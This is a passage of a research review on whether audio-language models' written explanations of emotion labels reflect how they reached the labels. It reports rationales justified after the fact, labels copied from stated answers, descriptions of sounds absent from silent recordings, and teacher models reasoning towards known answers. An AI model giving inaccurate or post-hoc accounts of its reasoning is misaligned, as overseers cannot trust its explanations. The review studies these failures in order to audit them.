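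Free prompts can also raise scores. In *Reasoning Beyond Majority Vote*, step-by-step prompting raised Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1 on podcast speech from 19.5% to 27.8%. Macro-F1 penalises both missed and false detections and counts every emotion equally. But whether scores rise or fall, a free prompt does not tie the phrase "low pitch" to a measurement of pitch.

Structured prompts supply the measurements. Shi and colleagues' own method, CCoT-Emo, builds what they call an emotion graph for each recording:

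1. Audio software measures seven properties of the voice: pitch, volume, intensity, speech rate, articulation rate, jitter and shimmer. Each becomes "low", "normal" or "high" relative to the rest of the dataset.
2. A text classifier rates the transcript as positive, negative or neutral, and another program picks out emotional keywords.
3. GPT-4 decides whether each vocal property supports, contradicts or is neutral towards the sentiment of the words.
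4. The audio model receives the graph with the recording and picks an emotion from a list.

The graphs raised average accuracy by 7.2 to 9.1 points over asking directly. Shi and colleagues describe the graph as an interpretable reasoning trace, but other programs assembled it before the audio model chose an answer, and the model outputs only the letter of an option. The graph's statements about the voice come from measurements, which helps their acoustic accuracy. But the graph doesn't show which of the listed information the model used to choose its answer.

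Shi and colleagues also removed parts of the graph. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy was 65.3% with the full graph, 62.4% without the acoustic properties, and 61.4% without the sentiment and keywords. Both parts therefore affected some labels, the text slightly more than the voice, but we can't infer from an average which part decided a particular label. When the model had to describe the voice instead of receiving measurements of it, accuracy fell to 63.1%, and many of its descriptions were as vague as "The tone is expressive".

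*VowelPrompt* (Wang, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives a text-only language model the transcript and written descriptions of individual vowels instead of the recording. Software finds each vowel in the recording and measures its pitch, loudness and duration, including how pitch and loudness change within the vowel. It adjusts the measurements for the speaker and the type of vowel, then converts them to phrases such as "very low volume". Since the model has no other access to the voice, an auditor can compare every acoustic claim it makes with the prompt, or change one phrase and see whether the label changes.

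The printed example shows why this is useful. A speaker tells a partner, "You've got to be more positive about things", and the model labels the speech "frustrated". Its rationale attributes "very high pitch slopes and variation" to the vowels in "got" and "some". The prompt gives "got" a very high pitch slope but only moderate pitch variation, and has no entry for "some", perhaps because the printed version is shortened. The rationale also describes the voice as intense, although none of the four vowels in the prompt is more than moderately loud. Accurate measurements in the prompt did not prevent these errors but made them easy to find.

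This approach is transparent, but its descriptions omit laughter, breathiness and anything else outside the chosen measurements. Because the explanation concerns a text model reading about a voice, it doesn't show how an audio model uses the sound.

A much smaller change to the prompt may also affect which evidence a model uses. *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers* (2026) gives an example in which a speech model had to say which word a speaker emphasised. The model guessed from the text and was wrong. When the researchers started its reasoning with "Based on the prosody", it described the actual emphasis and answered correctly. This is only one example, and it isn't about emotion. With emotion labels, the same opening might only make the model mention pitch more often, because it can plausibly describe a sad voice without using the audio.

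### Rationales written by a teacher model

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, requires thousands of written explanations. Researchers usually generate these with another language model, called the teacher, and then train the audio model, called the student, to reproduce them. What the student can learn therefore depends on the information the teacher was given.

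Zhang and colleagues used Google's Gemma-2-9B as the teacher, *Reasoning Beyond Majority Vote* used Qwen2.5-Omni, and Mai and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1.

| Teacher | Recording | Transcript | Acoustic measurements | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | Yes | Yes | Not among the listed inputs |

Gemma had the least to go on. It received a transcript and the correct emotion, with an instruction to explain the emotion. Anything it wrote about the speaker's tone was therefore an inference from the words and the label. If T is the transcript, we can write this as

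P(R | A, T, Y) = P(R | T, Y)

For a given transcript and label, the recording adds no information about what the teacher wrote. The student receives the recording, but it can best reproduce the teacher's text by working out the words and the emotion, then describing the kind of voice that usually goes with them. It may well use pitch to work out the emotion. But training doesn't reward it for reporting that pitch correctly, because the teacher's explanations for two recordings with the same words and label would be interchangeable even if one speaker shouted and the other whispered.

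Zhang and colleagues show two of the student model's answers about one MELD recording, in which the speaker says only "Yes!" When asked about the emotion, the model described the tone as neutral and the speaker as probably calm and composed. When asked whether the sentiment was positive, negative or neutral, it answered "positive" and described an "enthusiastic" yes, so its description of the voice changed with the label. The paper's automatic check of the rationales would not catch this, because it covers only the words the model quotes from the speaker, not its claims about tone. A language model scored those quotes 82.8 out of 100 for matching the transcript and 65.3 for supporting the correct emotion.

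The Qwen2.5-Omni teacher had the recording, so it could have described the actual voice. However, it was also given the correct label and told to explain how the emotion related to the words and to properties such as tone and pitch. It was not allowed to name the emotion, but it could still reason from the label. The student seems to have learned to write tentative rationales. For one recording that it labelled "sad", the tone "might be low and slow", the pitch "could be lower than normal" and the delivery "might be hesitant or even shaky". These phrases describe how a sad person could sound, and would suit almost any recording with that label.

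Ten listeners from the researchers' laboratory still accepted 72.5% of the label and rationale pairs when the label matched the dataset's, and 65.6% when it did not. Some of the non-matching labels may have been reasonable, since annotators often disagree. But the small difference also suggests that a fluent rationale can lead listeners to accept a questionable label.

AECoTD's teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had better evidence. It received the transcript with pitch, intensity, speech rate and articulation rate, each marked as above or below the median for the training data. It also received the pitch and intensity of seven successive segments, so it could correctly write that a voice rose towards the end. The student is a text model and also receives the measurements as text. Mai and colleagues do not explain what they did when DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported the wrong emotion. If they paired that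 reasoning with the correct label, they would have trained the student to give labels that contradict its reasoning.

Training also gave the explanation little weight. An error in the label counted 100 times as much as an error in any other token (a word or part of a word). Without this weighting, average recall on IEMOCAP fell from 72.2% to 64.1%, because the long explanations shifted the focus of training away from the label. The weighting helps accuracy, but it does little to train the student to get the explanation right.

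#### How strongly a known answer shapes the reasoning

*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) measured this effect in text models by giving a teacher a wrong answer in place of the correct one. The teacher ended on the wrong answer in 59.1% of 44 science questions, compared with the 13.3% expected by chance. A researcher could similarly test an emotion teacher that has the recording by swapping the label and comparing its descriptions of the voice. If the description changes with the label, for example from "slow and subdued" to "fast and tense", the teacher is basing it on the label.

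In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how such reasoning affects a model trained on it. They had one text model solve 935 maths problems, either without the answer or with the answer and a request to reason towards it. They kept only correct solutions and trained one copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1% on a maths benchmark, and the other scored 78.9%. The second copy also tended to state the answer near the start, which it had learned from its training data.

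The instruction mattered more than the presence of the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the teacher to derive it first, the loss shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3. The emotion prompts in *Beyond Classification* and *Reasoning Beyond Majority Vote* are the more harmful type because they ask for an explanation of a known emotion.

Lee and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions about knowledge and science. Choosing an emotion from a short list is more like answering those questions than solving a maths problem, so training on justifications could leave an emotion model's accuracy intact. Its developers would then be unable to tell from its scores that the model had learned to justify labels instead of inferring them.

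Showing the teacher the label does not always make its explanations unreliable. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), a study of images, found that explanations written with the label resembled those the teachers wrote without it, at least where the teachers had predicted correctly. Edits to the images also suggested that the evidence in the explanations was connected to the teachers' decisions. The study does not rule out justification after the fact. Its teachers could also see the images, whereas Gemma had no access to the recordings, so Gemma's remarks about tone have no comparable support.

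### What reasoning does to accuracy

Zhang and colleagues report the most striking gain, with an average score of 38.2% when they trained their model on labels alone and 58.1% when they trained it on explanations that quote the speaker. The gain looks less impressive given the composition of the test sets.

| Test | Trained on labels | Trained on explanations | Share of neutral recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
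| IEMOCAP, emotion | 18.6% | 58.6% | 18.6% |
| MELD, emotion | 47.9% | 54.1% | 48.1% |
| MELD, sentiment | 48.1% | 61.6% | 48.1% |

The label-only model scored almost exactly what it would have scored by always answering "neutral" on all three tests, and its printed answers are all neutral. It seems to have failed to learn the task, and that failure may account for much of the 20-point gain.

In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues used an audio encoder built for emotion, and the label-only model did recognise a range of emotions. Training on explanations raised accuracy on MELD from 47.1% to 53.0%. The gain came from neutral recordings, where accuracy rose from 64.7% to 83.8%. Accuracy fell for joy, sadness and surprise. With every emotion weighted equally, the average barely changed, from 29.3% to 29.2%.

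The gains from label-first training are smaller. In *Reasoning Beyond Majority Vote*, adding rationales to the training data raised macro-F1 from 30.1% to 36.1%. In AECoTD, the chain of thought added 1.4 points of average recall, while the acoustic measurements added 5.5. Both models give the label before the reasoning, so neither gain can come from reasoning toward a better label.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) offer an explanation in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. They trained three small text models to answer commonsense questions, with a teacher model's rationale placed before the answer, after it, or left out. Placing the rationale after the answer worked best for every model and dataset. On one dataset, GPT-2 scored 63.1% without rationales, 67.2% with the rationale first and 70.9% with the answer first. Shuffling the words in rationales placed after the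 answer had little effect, and GPT-2 still scored 69.6%. A few key words connecting the question to the answer worked as well as full rationales. The rationales improved the models by training them to associate each answer with relevant words, even when the rationales no longer made sense as reasoning.

An emotion model could benefit in the same way. Training on the words "disappointed", "slow" and "quiet" beside the label "sad" may help it learn the category, whether or not the speaker was quiet. More accurate labels would therefore not be evidence for the particular cues in its rationales.

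Training can make a model's answers more accurate while making its reasoning worse. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a teacher's solutions to medical exam questions. When they took the most common of 64 answers, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. But a language-model judge found that the share of reasoning steps with a factual error rose by an average of 16.1 percentage points per question, and two clinicians who checked a sample found a rise of about 13 points. The teacher had seen the correct option for only 4.3% of its solutions, yet these accounted for about a quarter of the increase. Jiang and colleagues see a risk in tasks where a short answer does little to constrain a detailed rationale. A one-word emotion label constrains a description of the voice even less.

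Comparisons between reasoning and direct answers have mixed results. *Unlocking Cognitive Capabilities and Analyzing the Perception-Logic Trade-off* (MERaLiON Team, 2026) compares a model that takes in audio and images with a version of the same model trained to reason. Reasoning raised emotion accuracy on MELD from 40.2% to 47.5% and sentiment accuracy from 50.6% to 53.0%, but lowered emotion accuracy on IEMOCAP from 65.1% to 42.6%. The team interprets this to mean that reasoning helps with dialogue rich in meaning and hurts where prosody matters, because the model focuses on logical content and neglects the sound of the voice.

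That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. IEMOCAP also consists of dialogue rich in meaning. The reasoning version had gone through extra training, mostly on written problems without sound. The drop might therefore come from that training rather than from reasoning itself. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, which left the models unchanged, step-by-step prompting slightly improved two of the three models on IEMOCAP. Recordings of fixed sentences would test the idea more directly.

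*Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions* (2026) supports a more general version of this claim. On a 0-to-1 scale, extended reasoning improved accuracy by about 0.03 when a model could recognise a sound pattern directly, and by 0.12 when the task had two steps. Labelling an emotion is usually closer to the first case.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Sound*, let models call audio tools while they reason, for example to remove noise, and then process the cleaned recording. Accuracy rose by only 0.43 to 1.56 points on ordinary MELD recordings, but by 11 to 37 points on recordings the researchers had distorted. When they removed the noise-removal tools, one model's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 33.2%, so a large part of the improvement came from better audio. A tool call has a real, recorded effect on what the model receives next,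 but the sentences around it, such as a remark that the cleaned voice sounds tense, are not guaranteed to have one.

Accuracy can give some evidence of whether emotion labels depend on the reasoning when only the reasoning changes. In Shi and colleagues' step-by-step experiment, accuracy changed while the model and recordings stayed the same, so the added text must have altered some of the labels. The cause could have been a remark about pitch, a guess about the speaker's situation or just the longer prompt, and we cannot determine which from accuracy alone.

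## Testing whether the label depends on the written reasoning

An auditor should check that a label and its rationale agree before testing whether the label depends on the rationale. This check takes the least work of the four tests. The auditor hides the label, asks a person or another language model which emotion the rationale supports, and compares the answer with the audio model's label. The dataset's label isn't used, because a rationale can argue consistently for a wrong answer.

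Models can fail this check. *Emotion-Coherent Reasoning for Multimodal LLMs via Emotional Rationale Verifier* (Rha, Yeo et al., 2025) describes a model that said a woman in a video was surprised or confused, then labelled her "happy". The label was correct, so an accuracy test would have missed the mismatch.

### Agreement in the details

A rationale can agree with the overall verdict and still be unreliable about details. Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales*, found this in a model that grades spoken English. They trained Qwen2-Audio on sentences read aloud by native speakers of Mandarin. The model grades the accuracy, fluency and prosody of each sentence, then the accuracy of every word and speech sound, on a five-step scale from "worst" to "excellent", and then writes a rationale.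 Like a model that labels emotions and explains its labels, it gives a verdict on a recording with a text that cites details of the sound.

Another language model classified the tone of 1,941 of these rationales as positive, neutral or negative. The tone matched the grading model's own grade for sentence accuracy in 88% to 91% of cases, depending on the grade. No rationale was positive when the grade was negative, or negative when the grade was positive. Parikh and colleagues then compared the rationales' remarks about particular items with the grades for those items.

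| Item the rationale mentions | Correlation with the model's grades | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the sentence | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Fluency of the sentence | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Prosody of the sentence | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy of a particular word | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy of a particular speech sound | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The rationales seldom mentioned individual words or sounds, and when they did, the remarks often had little to do with the grades the model had just given. One rationale placed a slight error in the "second letter" of "troops", which suggests the model was working from the spelling. Software identified these mentions, so the lower correlations are approximate.

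Parikh and colleagues call this comparison a measure of faithfulness, but the model gives its grades before the rationale, so the comparison measures whether the two agree. If emotion rationales follow the same pattern, "she sounds sad" will usually fit the label, while a remark about the stress on the word "hour" may not correspond to anything the model computed. An auditor who checks only the overall emotion would accept both statements.

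The check is also too easy when the rationale contains the label, because a reader can match "sad" to "sad" without weighing any evidence. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) addresses this problem for text explanations. It measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer when the observer already has the input. It first sorts the explanations by whether the observer could predict the answer from the explanation alone, which it calls leakage. It then averages the benefit over the two groups:

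LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

LAS₀ is the average gain in the observer's accuracy from explanations that do not leak the answer, and LAS₁ is the average gain from those that do. The score weights the two groups equally, so leaking explanations cannot dominate it even if there are many of them.

A simpler option for an auditor of emotion rationales is to run the agreement check twice, deleting the emotion words the second time. If a reader still infers "sad" from what remains, such as "low, quiet and slow", the description of the voice supports the label. If not, the agreement came from the emotion words.

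### Editing an audio model's reasoning

Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the rationale affected the label. Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested for such an effect in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* by editing the models' reasoning in the four ways that Lanham and colleagues had devised for text models. They used Qwen2.5-Omni and the version of Audio Flamingo 3 that Nvidia trained to reason before answering, with questions from three benchmarks. SAKURA has tracks on emotion, the speaker's gender, the language spoken and animal sounds, each with 500 multiple-choice questions. MMAR and MMAU each contribute 1,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds.

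Each model reasoned step by step about a recording and gave an answer. The researchers then shortened the reasoning, paraphrased it, inserted errors for the model to continue from, or replaced a growing share of it with "lorem ipsum" dummy text. They asked for the answer again and measured consistency, meaning how often the new answer matched the original.

Paraphrasing hardly ever changed the answer. The other three edits did, and the answer changed more often as the researchers removed or corrupted more of the text. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that both models' answers generally follow their reasoning. This is surprising for emotion, because text models depended least on written reasoning in tasks they could do without it, and choosing an emotion from a short list looks like such a task.

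### Changing the sound

The other half of the study tested whether the reasoning depends on the recording. Mousavi and colleagues changed the audio, had the audio model reason again, and used a Mistral language model to rate the new reasoning against the original on a scale from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (same meaning).

They changed the recordings in three ways. They added white noise at several levels, from 20 dB, where the recording is 100 times as powerful as the noise, to −20 dB, where the noise is 100 times as powerful as the recording. They silenced 20% to 100% of each recording, in chunks spread over its length. They also inserted a synthetic voice, no louder than the original sound, that repeated either the correct answer or a wrong one. The scores for the emotion track were as follows.

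| Change to the recording | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Slight noise (20 dB) | 4.22 | 4.05 |
| 20% silenced | 4.04 | 3.45 |
| Overwhelming noise (−20 dB) | 3.13 | 2.61 |
| 100% silenced | 3.10 | 2.64 |
| Voice repeats the correct answer | 3.55 | 2.88 |
| Voice repeats a wrong answer | 2.99 | 2.49 |

A high score is good after a slight change to the audio but a bad sign after total silence, when a model that relied on the sound should report no sound. Qwen2.5-Omni often did so, but Audio Flamingo 3 often described sounds that were not there, and its reasoning about silent files scored 3.65 on MMAU. Across the benchmarks, both models' answers and reasoning stayed fairly stable until the noise was as strong as the recording or more than 60% of the recording was silent.

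The score of 3.10 is hard to interpret without a score for unrelated pairs of rationales, which Mousavi and colleagues don't give. Rationales from the emotion track share a question and many stock phrases, so two of them may score well above 1 even if they concern different speakers. If unrelated pairs also average about 3, the original reasoning did depend on the recording, and Audio Flamingo 3 invented something different when it received silence. If they average about 2, part of the original reasoning would have been the same without any sound. An auditor can measure this average by scoring rationales for randomly paired recordings.

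On the animal track, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy fell from about 75% to about 25% when an inserted voice repeated a wrong answer. On the emotion track, inserting the wrong answer changed both models' reasoning slightly more than removing the whole recording did. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on words than on sound. However, the inserted speech is part of the recording, so a model influenced by it is still using the audio, though the wrong part of it. In another test, with questions that require both speech and background sounds, silencing either one hurt performance, and the models relied heavily on the speech.

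Mousavi and colleagues call the combined result a "multimodal disconnect": the answer follows the reasoning, but the reasoning is only weakly tied to the sound. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a paper on text models, offers a way to connect these two findings. It argues that in faithful reasoning, information flows from the prompt to the chain of thought and then to the answer. An audio model's prompt includes the recording, so damaging the recording tests the first link, and editing the reasoning tests the second.

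Testing the links separately can mislead, because a different sentence may account for each one. Suppose a rationale reads "Her voice is low and quiet. She sounds sad." The first sentence might depend on the recording but have no effect on the label, while the second determines the label but comes from the speaker's words. Both tests would be positive, even though the low voice had no effect on the label.

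### Changing only the written description

Tsangko and colleagues ran what looks like the reverse experiment. They left the recording intact and altered the written descriptions of six acoustic cues that, as the first section explained, they add to the prompt. They call these descriptions concept tokens. To find out whether the content of these tokens mattered, they gave Audio Flamingo 3 several false versions:

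- Shuffled: each recording received the tokens of another recording, so the descriptions were realistic but mostly wrong.
- Contradictory: every level was reversed, so "very low" became "very high", while middle values stayed the same.
- Corrupted: each token had a set chance of being replaced by a random one, up to 100%.

They scored the labels by unweighted average recall, which is the share of each emotion's recordings that the model labels correctly, averaged over the emotions. A model that always answers "neutral" on a four-emotion test scores 1 for neutral and 0 for the other three, which averages 0.25, even if most of the recordings are neutral. The results below are for 5,531 recordings from IEMOCAP.

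| Description added to the prompt | Unweighted average recall |
|---|---|
| None | 0.754 |
| Correct | 0.776 |
| Shuffled | 0.760 |
| Fully corrupted | 0.759 |
| Contradictory | 0.758 |

The model scored 0.018 higher with correct descriptions than with contradictory ones (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.025), and its score fell steadily as the share of corrupted tokens grew, so the content had some effect. But the model did no worse with a description that reversed the levels of the voice than with no description. Tsangko and colleagues conclude that the model combines the written cues with the sound and isn't dominated by them. On a German dataset of children talking to a robot, correct tokens also raised the score, but only from 0.253 to 0.269 on a five-way test where always guessing the same label scores 0.2.

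### Why the two results seem to disagree

Mousavi and colleagues found that damaging the written reasoning often changed the answer, while Tsangko and colleagues found that reversing a written description of the voice made almost no difference. These results conflict partly because the studies used different measures. The first counted changed answers, while the second compared average recall, which reflects only the net effect of gains and losses. If reversing the description corrected 300 of the 5,531 labels and made another 300 wrong, average recall might hardly move although more than a tenth of the labels had changed. Reporting how many labels changed, and in which direction, would remove this ambiguity.

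The texts also differed in origin and position. The concept tokens came from measurement software and appeared in the prompt. The model wrote most of the edited reasoning, which appeared where the model normally continues its own text. A model could therefore treat the tokens as a hint and the edited reasoning as its own unfinished answer. Low energy only loosely indicates sadness, so a model could also give weight to a reversed cue and still keep its label because the recording supports that label.

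A possibly more important difference is that the concept tokens describe the voice without naming an emotion, whereas a rationale often states the label. After writing "the speaker sounds sad", a model can produce the label "sad" by copying the word, whatever it wrote about pitch. Mousavi and colleagues do not describe a control for this, and copying would explain all four of their results. A paraphrase keeps the emotion word or a synonym, so the answer stays the same. Cutting the reasoning from the end tends to remove the conclusion first, and dummy text eventually overwrites it. An inserted error can lead the model to write a different conclusion, which it then copies.

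If this explanation is right, the two experiments are compatible. The label would depend on the rationale, but mainly because the model follows the emotion it has named there. The description of acoustic cues would have little effect on the label.

### Evidence for copying

The effect can be large in text models. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, studied school maths problems whose worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of each solution reduced the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, by 76 percentage points. The drop was only 4 points when Garcia removed the answer line before corrupting the same part. A researcher who ran only the first test would have concluded that the final steps of the calculation were crucial.

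Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line independently. The model's accuracy was as follows.

| Worked solution | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

Corrupting the steps lowered the score by only 5 points as long as the final answer line was right, while a wrong answer line lowered it by 60 points even when every step was correct. The steps still had some effect, since in some cases correct steps kept a wrong answer line from misleading the model. But an edit that changes both the steps and the answer line mostly measures the effect of the answer line.

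Garcia found that when models wrote their own solutions, fewer than 5% of the answers were fixed early, so the copying does not mean that the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason. The copying appeared when a model received a finished solution and had to give the final answer, as in most reasoning-edit tests. An edit test can therefore exaggerate how much the last line normally matters to the model's answer.

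Models differ greatly in how often they follow a wrong answer added to their reasoning. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it every time and Qwen 2.5-32B in about 1% of cases, although the larger model's test used a less emphatic wrong ending. Size is not the only factor. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) added a bare statement of a different answer to the end of a model's reasoning about factual questions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs gave the inserted answer 86% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained the same way did so 74% of the time. QwQ-32B, which has the same base model as that 32-billion-parameter model but learned to reason by reinforcement learning, did so only 10% of the time. An auditor therefore cannot use one model's results to judge how much another model copies.

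Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence from audio models in *Beyond Accuracy*. They gave models ready-made reasoning along with recordings from MMAR. One version of the reasoning used empty sentences, such as "the evidence points toward a specific answer", but ended by stating a wrong option. Another described rain, thunder and wind whatever the recording contained, and stated no answer. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models, with the share of questions they left unanswered in brackets.

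| Model | Own reasoning | Empty reasoning, wrong answer stated | False description, no answer stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 44.3% (8.4%) | 10.2% (17.5%) | 21.4% (50.5%) |
| AudSemThinker | 31.1% (35.2%) | 0.2% (14.2%) | 27.8% (26.0%) |
| Gemma-3n-E2B | 27.3% (7.2%) | 7.9% (2.0%) | 21.5% (37.5%) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 27.1% (16.9%) | 0.9% (2.3%) | 32.0% (21.5%) |
| R1-AQA | 21.6% (17.0%) | 0.7% (4.4%) | 22.0% (12.2%) |

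Three of the five models gave almost no correct answers when the written reasoning stated a wrong answer with no argument for it. Mentioning a storm that was not in the recording had much less effect. Qwen2.5-Omni seems to be an exception, but it left half of the questions unanswered in the storm condition. Among those it answered, 43% were correct, compared with 48% when it used its own reasoning.

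Li and colleagues take such changes as confirmation that written reasoning in capable models is not merely an after-the-fact justification. The drop caused by a wrong stated answer is weak support for this, since the text contained no reasoning to follow. But the storm description is not a fair test of whether descriptions matter. It ended with a remark that the source was hard to identify, so it favoured no option and gave the model a reason not to answer.

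A more pointed description can change an answer. For a recording of a parrot, Li and colleagues inserted confused reasoning that mentioned hooting and a nocturnal bird but concluded that the sound came from a tiger. Phi-4-Multimodal, which had previously answered "rooster", switched to "owl", an option that did not appear in the inserted text. AudSemThinker wrote that the hooting was characteristic of a tiger but answered "parrot", which would fail the agreement check. These are single examples about animal sounds, so emotion rationales need to be tested separately.

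### Repeating the edits without the emotion words

The remedy is to remove the label from the rationale before editing it. There is a precedent in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), where the prompt for paraphrasing a text model's reasoning tells the paraphraser to stop before the final answer. For an emotion rationale, stopping early is not enough, because the emotion can appear anywhere. A full test for a model that reasons before it gives the label could go as follows:

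1. Ask for the label several times with the original rationale, and several times with none. The first set shows how often the label changes by chance, and the second shows what the model answers from the recording alone.
2. Delete the label, its synonyms and any sentence that draws the conclusion. Ask for the label again before making any other change.
3. Repeat the edits on what is left. Shorten it, replace it with dummy text, and reverse the acoustic claims, for example from "low pitch" to "high pitch".
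4. Restore the original acoustic claims and conclusion, and change only the emotion word.

Step 2 matters because the deletion itself can disturb the model. In one experiment, Garcia replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." This caused Qwen 2.5-7B to put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. A more neutral sentence mostly fixed this, but even with the rest of the reasoning intact, the model was still less than half as accurate as it had been with the answer line.

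As an example of how to read the results, suppose that a model labels the woman in the line from the first section "sad" from the recording alone, and that its rationale cites low pitch and low energy. The table gives the label to expect if the model relied entirely on one source.

| Acoustic claims in the edited rationale | Emotion it names | Model copies the emotion word | Model uses the acoustic claims | Model uses the recording |
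|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pitch, low energy | Sad | Sad | Sad | Sad |
| High pitch, high energy | Sad | Sad | Angry | Sad |
| Low pitch, low energy | Angry | Angry | Sad | Sad |
| High pitch, high energy | None | Sad, from the recording | Angry | Sad |

Real models will probably mix these sources, so the useful measure is how often each edit changes the label across many recordings. The second and fourth rows are the most informative about acoustic cues. If reversing the claims changes the label only when the emotion word is missing, the model can use the description, but a stated conclusion overrides it.

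Words such as "subdued", "tense" and "cheerful" are difficult to handle in the deletion because they describe both a voice and an emotion. Keeping them may reveal the label, but removing them may cut much of the rationale's description of the voice. The auditor can run both versions and report the difference. Terms for measurable features, such as "low pitch" and "slow", cause less trouble, although a model may associate them so strongly with sadness that including them is almost the same as including the label.

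A model can copy its label from its rationale and still be reasoning as intended. It might infer "sad" from its description of a quiet voice, write the word down, and then repeat it as the label. The auditor then needs to test the step from the description to the first mention of the emotion. To do this, the auditor cuts the rationale just before that mention, reverses an acoustic claim, and lets the model write the rest. If the model now concludes that the speaker is angry, the claim affected the conclusion.

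Xiong and colleagues make the same distinction for text models, testing separately whether the reasoning's conclusion depends on its earlier steps and whether the final answer depends on that conclusion. For the first test, they inserted a misleading step and counted a model as faithful if it either openly corrected the step and kept its conclusion or followed the step and changed its conclusion to match. On hard science questions, six models did one or the other in 46% to 58% of cases on average. An emotion model could likewise correct a reversed claim by writing that the voice is actually low, so an auditor should read what the model writes next as well as record the label.

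## Checking the acoustic description against the recording

Editing a rationale can show whether the label depends on it, but not whether it describes the voice accurately. To check whether a speaker's voice was low, quiet or slow, an auditor has to return to the recording. Software can take the measurements, but it is harder to decide what each phrase means and which other voices to compare the speaker's with.

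### From phrases to measurements

The check takes six steps:

1. Split the rationale into single claims. "Her low, quiet voice" makes two.
2. Set aside the claims that no measurement of the voice could settle. "A tone heavy with regret" is an interpretation, so the auditor records it as uncheckable.
3. Measure the property that each remaining claim names.
4. Choose a baseline, which is the set of recordings that defines what counts as "low" or "fast".
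5. Sort each measurement into a bin, such as low, normal or high, using cut-offs fixed in advance, and compare the bin with the claim.
6. Count the true, false and uncheckable claims.

The auditor should report all three counts, because a model can avoid false claims by being vague. BLSP-Emo, a speech model built for emotion, labelled the woman in the line "sad" and wrote that "their tone suggests they are annoyed". This explanation contains no false claims about her pitch, loudness or pace because it doesn't mention them.

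openSMILE, a common tool for these measurements, computes the eGeMAPS features. *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction* (2026) describes the extended set as 88 numbers per recording. The software tracks pitch, loudness, resonances and voice quality over time, then summarises them with statistics such as the mean, standard deviation and slope. "Low pitch" is a claim about the mean, "monotonous" about the standard deviation and "rising" about the slope. No single number is enough to check "breathy" or "hoarse", but the set includes jitter, shimmer and the harmonics-to-noise ratio, which compares the regular part of the sound with the noise.

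Claims about one moment need a comparison with the rest of the recording. MERaLiON2, for example, generated the claim that the woman's energy increases noticeably when she mentions standing in line. An auditor can compare the loudness of that phrase with that of the rest of the clip. *Beyond saliency* (2025) similarly measures cues such as loudness, pitch and breathiness in the segments that an explanation method picked out as important, then compares them with the whole clip and with random segments of the same length.

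The measurements also have errors. *Can We Trust Machine Learning?* (2025) estimates speaking rate in two ways. With openSMILE, it counts voiced segments per second and assumes 1.5 words per segment. With Praat, another speech analysis program, it detects syllables from changes in intensity and divides the syllable count by the voiced duration. A borderline voice could be "slow" by one method and "normal" by the other, so an auditor should measure the clip and the baseline the same way. Loudness also depends on the distance to the microphone and on any later volume adjustment. If these varied between recordings, the auditor may be unable to check whether a voice was "quiet".

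### Low compared with whom?

The following example uses invented numbers. A man says "Kids are talking by the door", and a model labels the recording "sad". Its rationale reads: "His pitch is low. He speaks quietly and slowly, in a tone heavy with regret." For each measurement, the auditor calculates how far the clip lies from the average of the baseline, in standard deviations:

z = (clip − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation

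A value below −1 counts as low, quiet or slow, and a value above +1 as high, loud or fast.

| Claim | This clip | All speakers | Men only | His own recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pitch | 118 Hz | Mean 170, SD 45; z = −1.2; true | Mean 120, SD 20; z = −0.1; false | Mean 106, SD 6; z = +2.0; false |
| Quiet | 54 dB | Mean 62, SD 6; z = −1.3; true | Mean 63, SD 6; z = −1.5; true | Mean 60, SD 4; z = −1.5; true |
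| Slow | 4.1 syllables per second | Mean 4.2, SD 0.7; z = −0.1; false | Mean 4.3, SD 0.7; z = −0.3; false | Mean 4.9, SD 0.4; z = −2.0; true |

"Low pitch" is true relative to the whole dataset only because the women's voices raise the average. The man's pitch is ordinary compared with other men's and unusually high for him. Whether the auditor compares him with the whole dataset or with his own recordings, two claims are true, one is false and one is uncheckable. But the false claim is "slow" in the first comparison and "low pitch" in the second, so the totals alone would not show the disagreement.

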